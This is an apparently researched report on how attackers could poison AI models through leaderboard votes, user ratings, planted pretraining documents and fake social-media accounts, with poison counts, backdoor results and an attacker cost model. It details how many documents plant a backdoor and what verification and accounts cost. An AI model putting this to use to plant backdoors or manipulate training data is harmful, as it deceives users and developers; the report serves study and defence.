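The leaderboard could also ignore votes on prompts that somebody has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to retrain its software for each one. The total would be about $450,000 for 206,000 prompts, but only about $6,900 if the rule applied just to the 3,127 prompts that led to a vote. Even the lower figure may be too high, since Min and colleagues' software often identified models from their answers to prompts that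 were not in its training data.

Both teams also tested software for detecting accounts with unusual voting patterns. It caught attackers who voted at random when their own model was absent, but missed those whose other votes followed the public ranking. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly inaccurate scores made such attackers easier to catch but made the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model that would probably lose, based on past results. Even with the strictest version, the attackers' model still gained an average of six or seven places, and this kind of filter would also discard honest votes for a model that had improved.

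Huang and colleagues reported the problem to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. By January 2025, the site had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from software. The developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) suggests counting only votes from verified, logged-in users towards official rankings.

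### Poisoning a model through its users' ratings

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train on these ratings. An attacker can't write the answer, so they first have to get the model to produce the false claim. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and simulated a user who approved the false one. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, so this first step can work on a large commercial model. They tested the effect of training on the ratings only on small open models with about 7 billion parameters.

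In the main experiment, 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned to promote a false claim about an invented animal called a wag. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards, with little change in its general ability. For false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings had a clear effect even among 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false news in 73% of questions, up from 34% before the attack.

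The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, and with 200 poisoned ratings the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it a new fact.

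The training method also made a large difference. The main results come from KTO, which learns from individual approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false claim in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. The gap between 65% with KTO and 11% with DPO suggests the choice of method could be a useful defence, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable. They tested no defences, but they contacted major AI companies about the problem.

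Some developers use people's ratings to train a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that poisoned preferences can pass through both steps and make a language model speak well or badly of a chosen subject. Praise was generally easier to plant than criticism. The attack failed if it had too little effect on the reward model, so a developer could test the reward model for bias before using it.

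### Why do these attacks need fewer contributions?

An attacker may need to get about as many poisoned ratings into the training data as poisoned web documents. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned ratings, and earlier work on backdoors used 250 planted documents, though the comparison is rough because the experiments had different goals and models. The attacker would have to post about 6,300 blog comments to get 250 documents into a training set, whereas a developer that doesn't filter its ratings might use all 200. Labels and ratings also train the model directly on which answer to prefer, and their datasets are much smaller than those of web text.

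Leaderboards can reduce this advantage by pairing models at random. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, random pairing forced the attacker to submit about 66 prompts for every useful vote. A labelling company can similarly assign tasks at random. It can also collect more labels on disputed items and insert test questions, neither of which is possible with comments on someone else's blog.

A company that controls sign-up can also require a login, limit each account's contributions, or give more weight to accounts it has reason to trust. If it pays its workers, it can check whether several accounts send their earnings to the same place. When it finds a fake account, it can delete all of that account's past labels before the next training run. But stricter sign-up may change who takes part. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a leaderboard differently once they are no longer anonymous.

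Chatbot ratings are harder to protect than paid labels because users choose their own prompts, and usually nobody else rates the same answer. With a limit of ten ratings per account, an attacker would still need only 20 accounts to submit 200 ratings. A developer could also show a sample of highly rated answers to randomly chosen reviewers before training on them. This would restore some of the protection of majority voting, but the developer would have to pay for the extra reviews.

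## How much planted data does it take to change a model?

The answer depends on whether an attack needs a certain fraction of the training set (the poison share) or a certain number of planted documents (the poison count). If the share matters, size alone protects a large training set. GPT-6 Astra's text data contains more than 10 trillion tokens, so 0.1% of it would be 10 billion tokens, or about 200 million comments the length of those Graf and colleagues planted. If the count matters, the attacker needs the same number of documents however much honest text the developer adds, and limiting each source to a percentage of the data would give little protection.

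### Early experiments with a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive post-training (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted. They then put each model through clean post-training to turn it into a chatbot.

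The researchers tried three backdoors, each with a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat private text from its instructions, or comply with harmful requests. They also tried belief manipulation by planting answers to 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers against Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons.

The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best, and some models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger. The backdoor for repeating private text also survived, and larger models leaked more. Belief manipulation left a consistent bias towards the planted side, even on questions with new wording. Only the backdoor for harmful requests failed. When the trigger was present, models with this backdoor often wrote incoherent answers but were no less safe than clean models.

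The team then repeated the gibberish attack with smaller shares. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect. Because every model had trained on the same amount of text, a given share always meant the same number of planted tokens, so the results could not show whether the share or the number mattered.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they gave larger models more clean text but the same number of planted documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for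 using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor again made models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 100 documents the attack did not work, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The effect was about the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model.

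Clean text probably doesn't dilute such a backdoor because it never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

An experiment that needed less computing power tested a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, using poison shares between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. More were needed when many appeared in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

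The same pattern held in fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

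The earlier results fit this account. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 1 million tokens (0.001% of the training data) were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, but 100,000 tokens (0.0001%) were not clearly enough.

### Would 250 comments be enough?

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set to match 250 of these documents. At the inclusion probability for pages with comments, the attacker would have to post roughly 210,000 comments instead of 6,300. Souly and colleagues did not vary document length in their main experiments, so the real number could be anywhere in between.

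The largest training set in the study was also only about a fortieth the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The researchers measured the pretraining backdoors before any post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. They left open how often such backdoors survive realistic post-training and whether more complex behaviours need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data and that the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

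Later work suggests that more complex behaviours need more planted data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and put them through three stages of clean post-training. With 250 planted documents, the finished agent never ran the command in any of the five runs. With 2,500 documents, the most successful attack was on a 4-billion-parameter model, which produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts.

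The figure reached 93% for the more effective of two triggers at a poison share of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents. These experiments don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the other trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 21% and a 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on more text, scored 0.8%. The extra text seems to have diluted the poison, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at 0.1% varied from 4% to 20%.

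Fine-tuning experiments also show different thresholds for different behaviours. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor for harmful actions depended on the number of poisoned examples and never took hold with fewer than 750. The trigger matters too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that require several phrases to appear together, and with ten phrases most runs failed even with 10,000 samples.

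An attacker therefore can't assume that 250 documents will produce whatever behaviour they want. But even if an attack needed several thousand, those would still be a tiny share of a modern training set.

### Does post-training remove backdoors?

Post-training removes some backdoors but barely weakens others. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models, the more effective trigger worked on 92% of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 93% after the last. Its success rate also rose with model size, from 13% at 600 million parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. All three sizes had trained on the same poisoned data, so the larger models seem to have retained the backdoor better.

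In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time in a 1.7-billion-parameter model until clean training on people's preferences deactivated it. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that clean reinforcement learning instead strengthened a dormant planted behaviour that happened to earn higher rewards, although it did not strengthen a more weakly planted one.

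These results suggest that the outcome depends partly on whether post-training covers the planted behaviour. Safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which may be why that backdoor disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' models. Post-training would not normally include an obscure trigger followed by gibberish.

### How much planted text does it take to shift a preference?

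Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation on five models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They paired Citroën with Renault, Boeing with Airbus, and Pfizer with Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, planted 40 of them in the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

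The test compared two versions of each answer that differed only in which name won, and recorded which version the model assigned a higher probability. The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version in 52.5% of pairs. Poisoning raised this by 11 percentage points at the lowest share of poisoned data and by 19 points at the two higher shares. After post-training on clean chat and safety examples, the increase was 2 to 3 points at all three shares.

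Graf and colleagues report their results by the planted share of the training data. Because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the results can also be compared by the number of planted tokens. The table pairs a small model with a larger one that received about the same number of planted tokens.

| Planted tokens | Poison share | Model parameters | Rise before post-training | Rise after post-training |
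|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 280,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before post-training, the same number of planted tokens had nearly the same effect even when their share of the training data differed tenfold. This suggests that the count matters for belief manipulation too. The evidence is weaker than Souly and colleagues' evidence for backdoors, because Graf and colleagues always increased model size and training set size together. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could hide some of the effect of diluting the planted data.

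After post-training, the larger models kept much less of the bias than the small ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. The figures above come from planted text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like ordinary comments, the bias in the 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared after post-training.

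A backdoor may therefore survive post-training more easily than a preference. Post-training data contains many ordinary questions and balanced answers, which may reduce a model's bias, but it is unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger. However, Zhang and colleagues found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with different post-training data and an additional stage of preference training. The remaining shift of 2 to 3 points in Graf and colleagues' largest model could also be noise, since they had only 20 test questions per pair. If the shift is real, though, it would affect everyone who asks about the two brands.

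The attack also takes far more than 250 comments. The lowest share of planted data for the 1.3-billion-parameter model was about 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 short comments in the training set. An attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many included, given the probability that a page with comments ends up in the training set. Posting more brings diminishing returns, as raising the share from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points before post-training.

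Research on planting false facts suggests that it takes similar amounts of text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to accept a false fact typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts accepted 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Both studies fine-tuned finished models, so they do not show how much text an attacker would need in pretraining.

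### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German words, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

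The effect seems to depend on contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the likely cause. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the fraction of the trait that the trained model shows is

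L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 100 poisoned examples, the result stays below about 6% however much clean data the developer adds.

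The experiments also showed that the backdoor required a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 for the 8-billion-parameter model when the training set included 100,000 clean ones. Its strength also depended on the share of poisoned lists. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were. At very low shares, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

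A similar effect appeared without a second model passing on the trait. After fine-tuning on 600 examples that gave an outdated name when asked for a bird, the model answered as if it were the 19th century in 8% of responses to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples that gave current names raised this to 72%.

These results come from fine-tuning small models, and the effect may not occur in pretraining. It also applies mainly to backdoors, because removing the names from the number lists eliminated it. But the results undermine one plausible safety check, which is to train a test model on only the suspicious batch of data. A developer who does this may see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with similar clean data.

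### Where the share may still matter

Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on human feedback in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a universal backdoor, meaning one that works on any harmful request. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, however, poisoning 1% of the ratings was enough to promote false financial news. A narrow goal may need less poisoned data than a broad one, though the training methods also differed.

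The share probably matters most for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poison share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. Each comparison used training runs of similar length, so the measurements alone cannot separate share from count. The theory behind the law does use the share, because the model fits a mixture of clean and corrupted data, and a fixed amount of corruption makes up less of a larger mixture. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, ordinary language appears throughout the clean data, which can correct what the corrupted text teaches.

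| Type of attack | Count or share? | Evidence | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Count | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents work at every size, 100 do not | 13 billion parameters |
| Switch to German after a trigger | Count | Souly and colleagues: similar success at shares from 0.1% to 5% | 6.9 billion |
| Harmful answers after a trigger, planted in fine-tuning | Count | Souly and colleagues: 100 times more clean data makes little difference | 8 billion, and GPT-3.5 Turbo (size unpublished) |
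| Harmful agent actions, planted in pretraining | Unclear | Hu and colleagues: 250 documents fail, a share of 0.1% works | 4 billion |
| Harmful agent actions, planted in fine-tuning | Count | Pallakonda and colleagues: nothing works below 750 examples | 4 billion |
| Hidden trait linked to a name, planted in fine-tuning | Both | Clarke and colleagues: about 500 examples needed, and similar clean data strengthens the effect | 8 billion |
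| Belief manipulation, before post-training | Probably count | Graf and colleagues: similar effect from equal numbers of planted tokens | 1.3 billion |
| Belief manipulation, after post-training | Unclear | Graf and colleagues: 2 to 3 points remain; Zhang and colleagues: a consistent bias remains at 0.1% | 7 billion |
| General loss of quality | Probably share | Halder and colleagues: damage follows a power law in the share | At least 774 million |

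## What does it cost to create and keep fake accounts?

Planting several thousand posts on a platform that requires accounts can take hundreds of accounts, so whether an attacker can afford it depends partly on what each account costs. That cost includes registering the account and passing the platform's checks, usually phone verification. The account may also need some age and a record of ordinary posts before a community accepts it. The attacker also has to hide that one party runs all the accounts, write their posts, and replace banned accounts. Researchers have measured the cost of phone verification much better than the other costs.

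### The price of a phone verification

Most online platforms send a code by text message (SMS) to the phone number a new user gives, to confirm that the user is human. Vendors sell a way past this check by receiving the code on a number they control and passing it to the buyer.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and favoured those that openly publish their prices and stock. A script collects the data, and the averages give more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

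The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices from data collected between July 2024 and July 2025. The index included four vendors at a time.

| Country | Average price, all platforms | Platform | Average price, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
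| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta (probably Facebook) | $0.08 |

Prices vary widely around the averages. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US phone number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, suggested that messaging apps may vet new users more strictly.

These are asking prices for a single verification, and a verified account may still not last. WhatsApp, for example, says it also uses technical and behavioural signals to screen users.

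Vendors also sell verifications for OpenAI accounts, which attackers could use to submit poisoned user feedback. COTSI gives a typical price of about 50 cents per verification. At ten ratings per account, submitting 200 poisoned ratings would take 20 accounts, which would cost about $10 to verify.

### Why physical SIM cards cost more

The Cambridge researchers tested the market by trying to verify US Facebook accounts. They succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of phone number.

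Virtual numbers come from companies that supply them in bulk to businesses. They are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies the supplier, and many platforms block them. A number from an ordinary mobile operator looks like any other customer's. A vendor that offers such numbers in bulk needs a SIM farm, which is a large collection of SIM cards and the equipment to run them.

A vendor can spread the cost of a SIM card over many sales, because one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. In a House of Lords debate, Lord Vaux described an advertisement for 1,000 pay-as-you-go SIM cards at £999 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). That is about $1.35 per card, which a vendor would recover by selling 14 verifications at the average UK price of 10 cents.

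The equipment costs more but is still affordable. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025), an assessment of the UK's planned ban on SIM farms, found a device with 16 SIM slots on sale for £1,135.20. If each card brought in 100 sales at 10 cents each, the revenue from fewer than 200 cards would cover the cost of the device and the cards.

Verifying an account is expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. The ID rule probably also makes it harder for one buyer to collect thousands of cards unnoticed. The average verification in Japan costs about 19 times as much as in the United States.

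However, expensive SIM cards in one country don't necessarily protect discussions there. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. These apps show users' phone numbers, so a foreign number can reveal a fake account. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections, probably because an account registered in one country can post about another without most readers noticing.

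An attacker who plants training data to influence what a model learns about Japanese politics can write in Japanese from accounts registered with Russian or British phone numbers. X now shows an account's country of origin, but many vendors offer ways around such labels.

### What has the UK ban on SIM farms changed?

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026 and made it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a good reason. The fine is unlimited in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The ban was due to start six months later, and *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) quoted the fraud minister on 3 November as saying it was in force.

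There seem to be no published figures yet on whether UK verification prices have risen since then. Jackson reported eight arrests and the seizure of SIM farm equipment, but the investigation concerned stolen payment card details, and the police may have begun it before the ban. In Baldock (2026), *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, a National Crime Agency official says SIM farms let criminals create huge numbers of fake accounts. The ban mainly targets scam texts and calls, though, and the Home Office planned to judge it partly by counting seized devices and prosecutions, which would not show whether fake accounts had become more expensive.

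The ban on SIM farms will probably have a modest effect. The bill defined a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more removable physical SIM cards. Lord Vaux proposed adding virtual SIMs (eSIMs), which are replacing physical cards in new phones, but withdrew the amendment after the minister pointed out that the government could extend the ban later. Mobile UK, which represents the network operators, had warned that the ban might be ineffective, citing one operator's finding that spammers now mostly used devices with a single SIM (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate*, 2025).

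The ban also has little reach abroad. A Russian law against registering accounts for other people gives some idea of what to expect. Vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025 but continued to sell numbers from other countries. If UK numbers became scarce, buyers could buy cheap numbers from another country, except on apps where a British number matters.

Another UK measure may do even less about fake accounts. Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* describes rules from July 2026 that require networks to impose volume limits on pay-as-you-go SIM cards to prevent mass texting. Verifying an account involves receiving one text, so a limit on sending texts would not prevent it.

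### What does an established account cost?

Published prices for established accounts are far higher than those for phone verifications. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined about 38,000 accounts for sale and found median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok.

Sellers often ask for more than buyers pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 accounts listed on one marketplace at a combined price of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. A few listings above $1 million pull up that average. The 1,590 completed transactions that disclosed a price totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each.

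Buyers of these accounts are paying largely for followers, which an attacker on training data may not need. A crawler copies a comment whether or not anyone has read it, although followers could help if a developer selects popular posts. The attacker needs an account that looks ordinary enough to keep posting. There seems to be little research on the price of accounts sold only for their age, so $298 is a poor estimate of this attack's cost.

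The attacker can also register new accounts and wait. This costs little if the accounts sit idle, but the platform may remove some of them before the attacker needs them. Restricting accounts for their first 30 days therefore mostly delays the attacker. The delay hinders someone reacting to this week's news more than someone who wants to influence a model that a developer will train next year.

### Phone farms and the cost of hiding common control

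A platform can look for accounts that share a device or an internet connection. Some vendors that sell phone verifications also route web traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from. Phone farms give the operator many real or simulated phones to run accounts from.

The security company Human Security bought a phone farm kit and took apart its hardware and software. It estimated that a criminal group could run a phone farm for $2,790 a month (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). The cheapest hardware uses circuit boards from discarded phones. An operator can also rent "cloud phones", which run in a data centre and can change their apparent model and other identifying details on demand. One person can control the whole fleet using software that comes with documentation and customer support.

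The estimate comes from a company that sells protection against this kind of fraud, and it describes scams rather than data poisoning. The monthly cost per account would be $27.90 if the farm ran 100 accounts and $2.79 if it ran 1,000. An attacker who posts a few comments from each account may not need a phone farm if the platform's checks are weak.

### How much have language models reduced the cost?

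Muncaster reports Human Security's view that AI can now generate an account's persona and everything it writes, and that one bot can sustain hundreds of conversations at once. AI also writes the scripts that control the phones, which used to take engineering skill. These claims are plausible, but the company did not measure how much money the tools save.

A rough calculation suggests that using a language model instead of a paid writer saves little money on a few thousand short comments. Suppose the model costs $10 per million tokens and reads 1,000 tokens of discussion before writing a 50-token comment. Each comment then costs about one cent. A person who earns $6 an hour and writes one comment a minute costs ten cents per comment. For 6,300 comments, the model costs $66 and the person $630. A company that wants to promote a product could afford either.

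The savings matter more for account histories. Writing 100 ordinary comments for each of 500 accounts would take a person more than 800 hours and cost an attacker $5,000. The language model would write all 50,000 for about $525, or roughly $1 per account. It could also keep each account's interests and style consistent, which is difficult for a few people writing as 500. But it cannot make an account older, because the platform records when each comment arrived.

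### A simple cost model

Splitting the cost per account, *c*, into these parts gives:

accounts needed = posts attempted / posts per account before removal

total cost = accounts needed × (price / verification success rate + upkeep)

With *N* for posts attempted, *k* for posts per account, *p* for the price of a verification, *s* for its success rate and *u* for upkeep, this becomes

total cost = (N/k) × (p/s + u)

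The price is divided by the success rate because the attacker also pays for failed attempts. At a success rate of 21%, an attacker buys nearly five verifications for every account that works. Upkeep covers everything the attacker spends on an account after registration, including building its history and disguising it.

Suppose an attacker wants to make 10,000 posts and each account manages 20 before the platform removes it. Each verification attempt costs $0.26 and succeeds 90% of the time, and upkeep is $1 per account, about the cost of the written history above. The attacker needs 500 accounts at $1.29 each, or about $640 in total. The table shows the effect of each defence by changing one value at a time. All the values are illustrative, although some of the prices and success rates come from the Cambridge study.

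| Defence | Term that changes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $640 |
| Platform blocks most virtual numbers | *s* falls from 90% to 21% | $1,120 |
| Faster moderation or a tighter quota | *k* falls from 20 to 5 | $2,580 |
| Platform detects shared devices and young accounts | *u* rises from $1 to $5 | $2,640 |
| SIM prices and ID rules like Japan's, everywhere | *p* rises from $0.26 to $4.93 | $3,240 |
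| Stricter curation by the developer | *N* rises from 10,000 to 100,000 | $6,440 |
| Lower *k*, higher *u* and higher *p* together | *k* = 5, *u* = $5, *p* = $4.93 | $20,960 |

Moderation and quotas multiply the whole cost, whereas a higher verification price raises only one part of it. In the first row, verification accounts for 29 cents of the $1.29, so free verification would save the attacker only 22%. The verification price is the best-measured one, but better evidence on upkeep would improve the estimate more. For a platform that checks identity documents, *p* would be the price of a verified identity, which attackers buy in a different market.

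The $640 total is about 6 cents per post, close to the price of a ready-made service. COTSI cites a 2022/2023 report by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in which €10 bought 200 comments, or 5 euro cents each. The agreement is partly luck, since the upkeep and the number of posts per account are guesses. But it suggests that the model's estimate is the right order of magnitude for an attacker facing weak defences.

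The number of posts needed is at least as uncertain as the price of accounts. If a backdoor takes 210,000 comments, the higher estimate in the previous section, the same accounts would cost about $13,500. That price would deter a prankster but not a government or a large company.

### Where the model misleads

In the model, the attacker buys new accounts for every attack, but accounts that survive can be reused. If all 500 accounts survived the first campaign, a second would cost only the $500 upkeep. One account can also promote several products or claims at once, so an agency with many clients could divide the cost among them. A platform that removes planted posts but leaves the accounts open makes reuse easy.

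Hijacked accounts don't fit the formula either. Their owners have already passed the phone check and built up a genuine history, so the attacker pays for stolen login details instead of *p*/*s* and may need little else. These accounts can also meet rules about account age and reputation. But the real owner may notice and report the theft, which could leave the attacker with only a few posts per account.

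For new accounts, the average number of posts before removal can obscure the serious risk of losing many accounts at once. The formula assumes that removals are independent, but accounts under common control often share devices, connections or habits, so a platform that recognises one may find the rest. If it bans all 500 after five posts each, the attacker has made 2,500 posts instead of 10,000 and has to start again. How much the attacker loses depends on whether a crawler copied the posts before the platform removed them.

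Finally, the cost per account is constant in the model, but a phone farm is mostly a fixed expense. A farm that costs $2,790 a month adds $5.58 to the cost of each of 500 accounts but only 56 cents to each of 5,000. Large attackers therefore pay less per account than small ones. Bulk buying might raise verification prices, as seems to happen on messaging apps before elections. But vendors keep millions of US and UK verifications in stock, so an order for a few thousand would probably make little difference.

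## Has anyone used fake accounts to influence AI models?

People have planted false and promotional text for chatbots to find, and some of it has changed chatbots' answers. The evidence that fake accounts did the planting is much weaker. Most reported cases also involve text that a chatbot looked up while answering a question, rather than text it was trained on.

Some cases show only that somebody wants to influence AI models. Others show that someone planted text on a real platform, or that a chatbot repeated planted text after a web search. The strongest evidence would show that planted text changed a trained model.

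### Retrieval and training

A chatbot with web search turns the user's question into search queries, receives short extracts or whole pages, and adds that text to the question before the model writes an answer. Unlike training, this process, called retrieval, does not change the model's parameters.

People often confuse poisoning a model's training data with planting text that a chatbot retrieves when it answers. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about which tech journalists were best at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the piece's title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the article, because developers do not retrain their models overnight. The journalist used a personal website and no fake accounts.

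DFRLab points out that a developer can block a propaganda site from a chatbot's searches, but must retrain the model to fully remove what it has learned from the site. Later training may weaken some planted effects, as the experiments on post-training found.

A tester can often tell whether planted text reached an answer through the model's training data or through web search by asking the question again with search turned off. It also helps to check which pages the answer cites and whether the planted text is newer than the training data.

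### Covert marketing on Reddit

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators said companies selling these products had been posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up the posts. The community has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*.

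PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) gives more of the moderators' account. Someone starts a thread with a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype, and many honest members reply. Once the thread is popular, brands slip in mentions of their products. Some of the accounts they use have been "warmed up" with posts on unrelated subjects, while others belong to real people the brands pay.

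The claim that this campaign used fake accounts is therefore unproven. Moderators can see what an account posts but not which device or connection it uses, and one moderator told reporters that detection had mostly become "pattern recognition". Neither PPC Land nor TechSpot, which also covered the story, identifies the accounts or compares chatbots' answers before and after the campaign.

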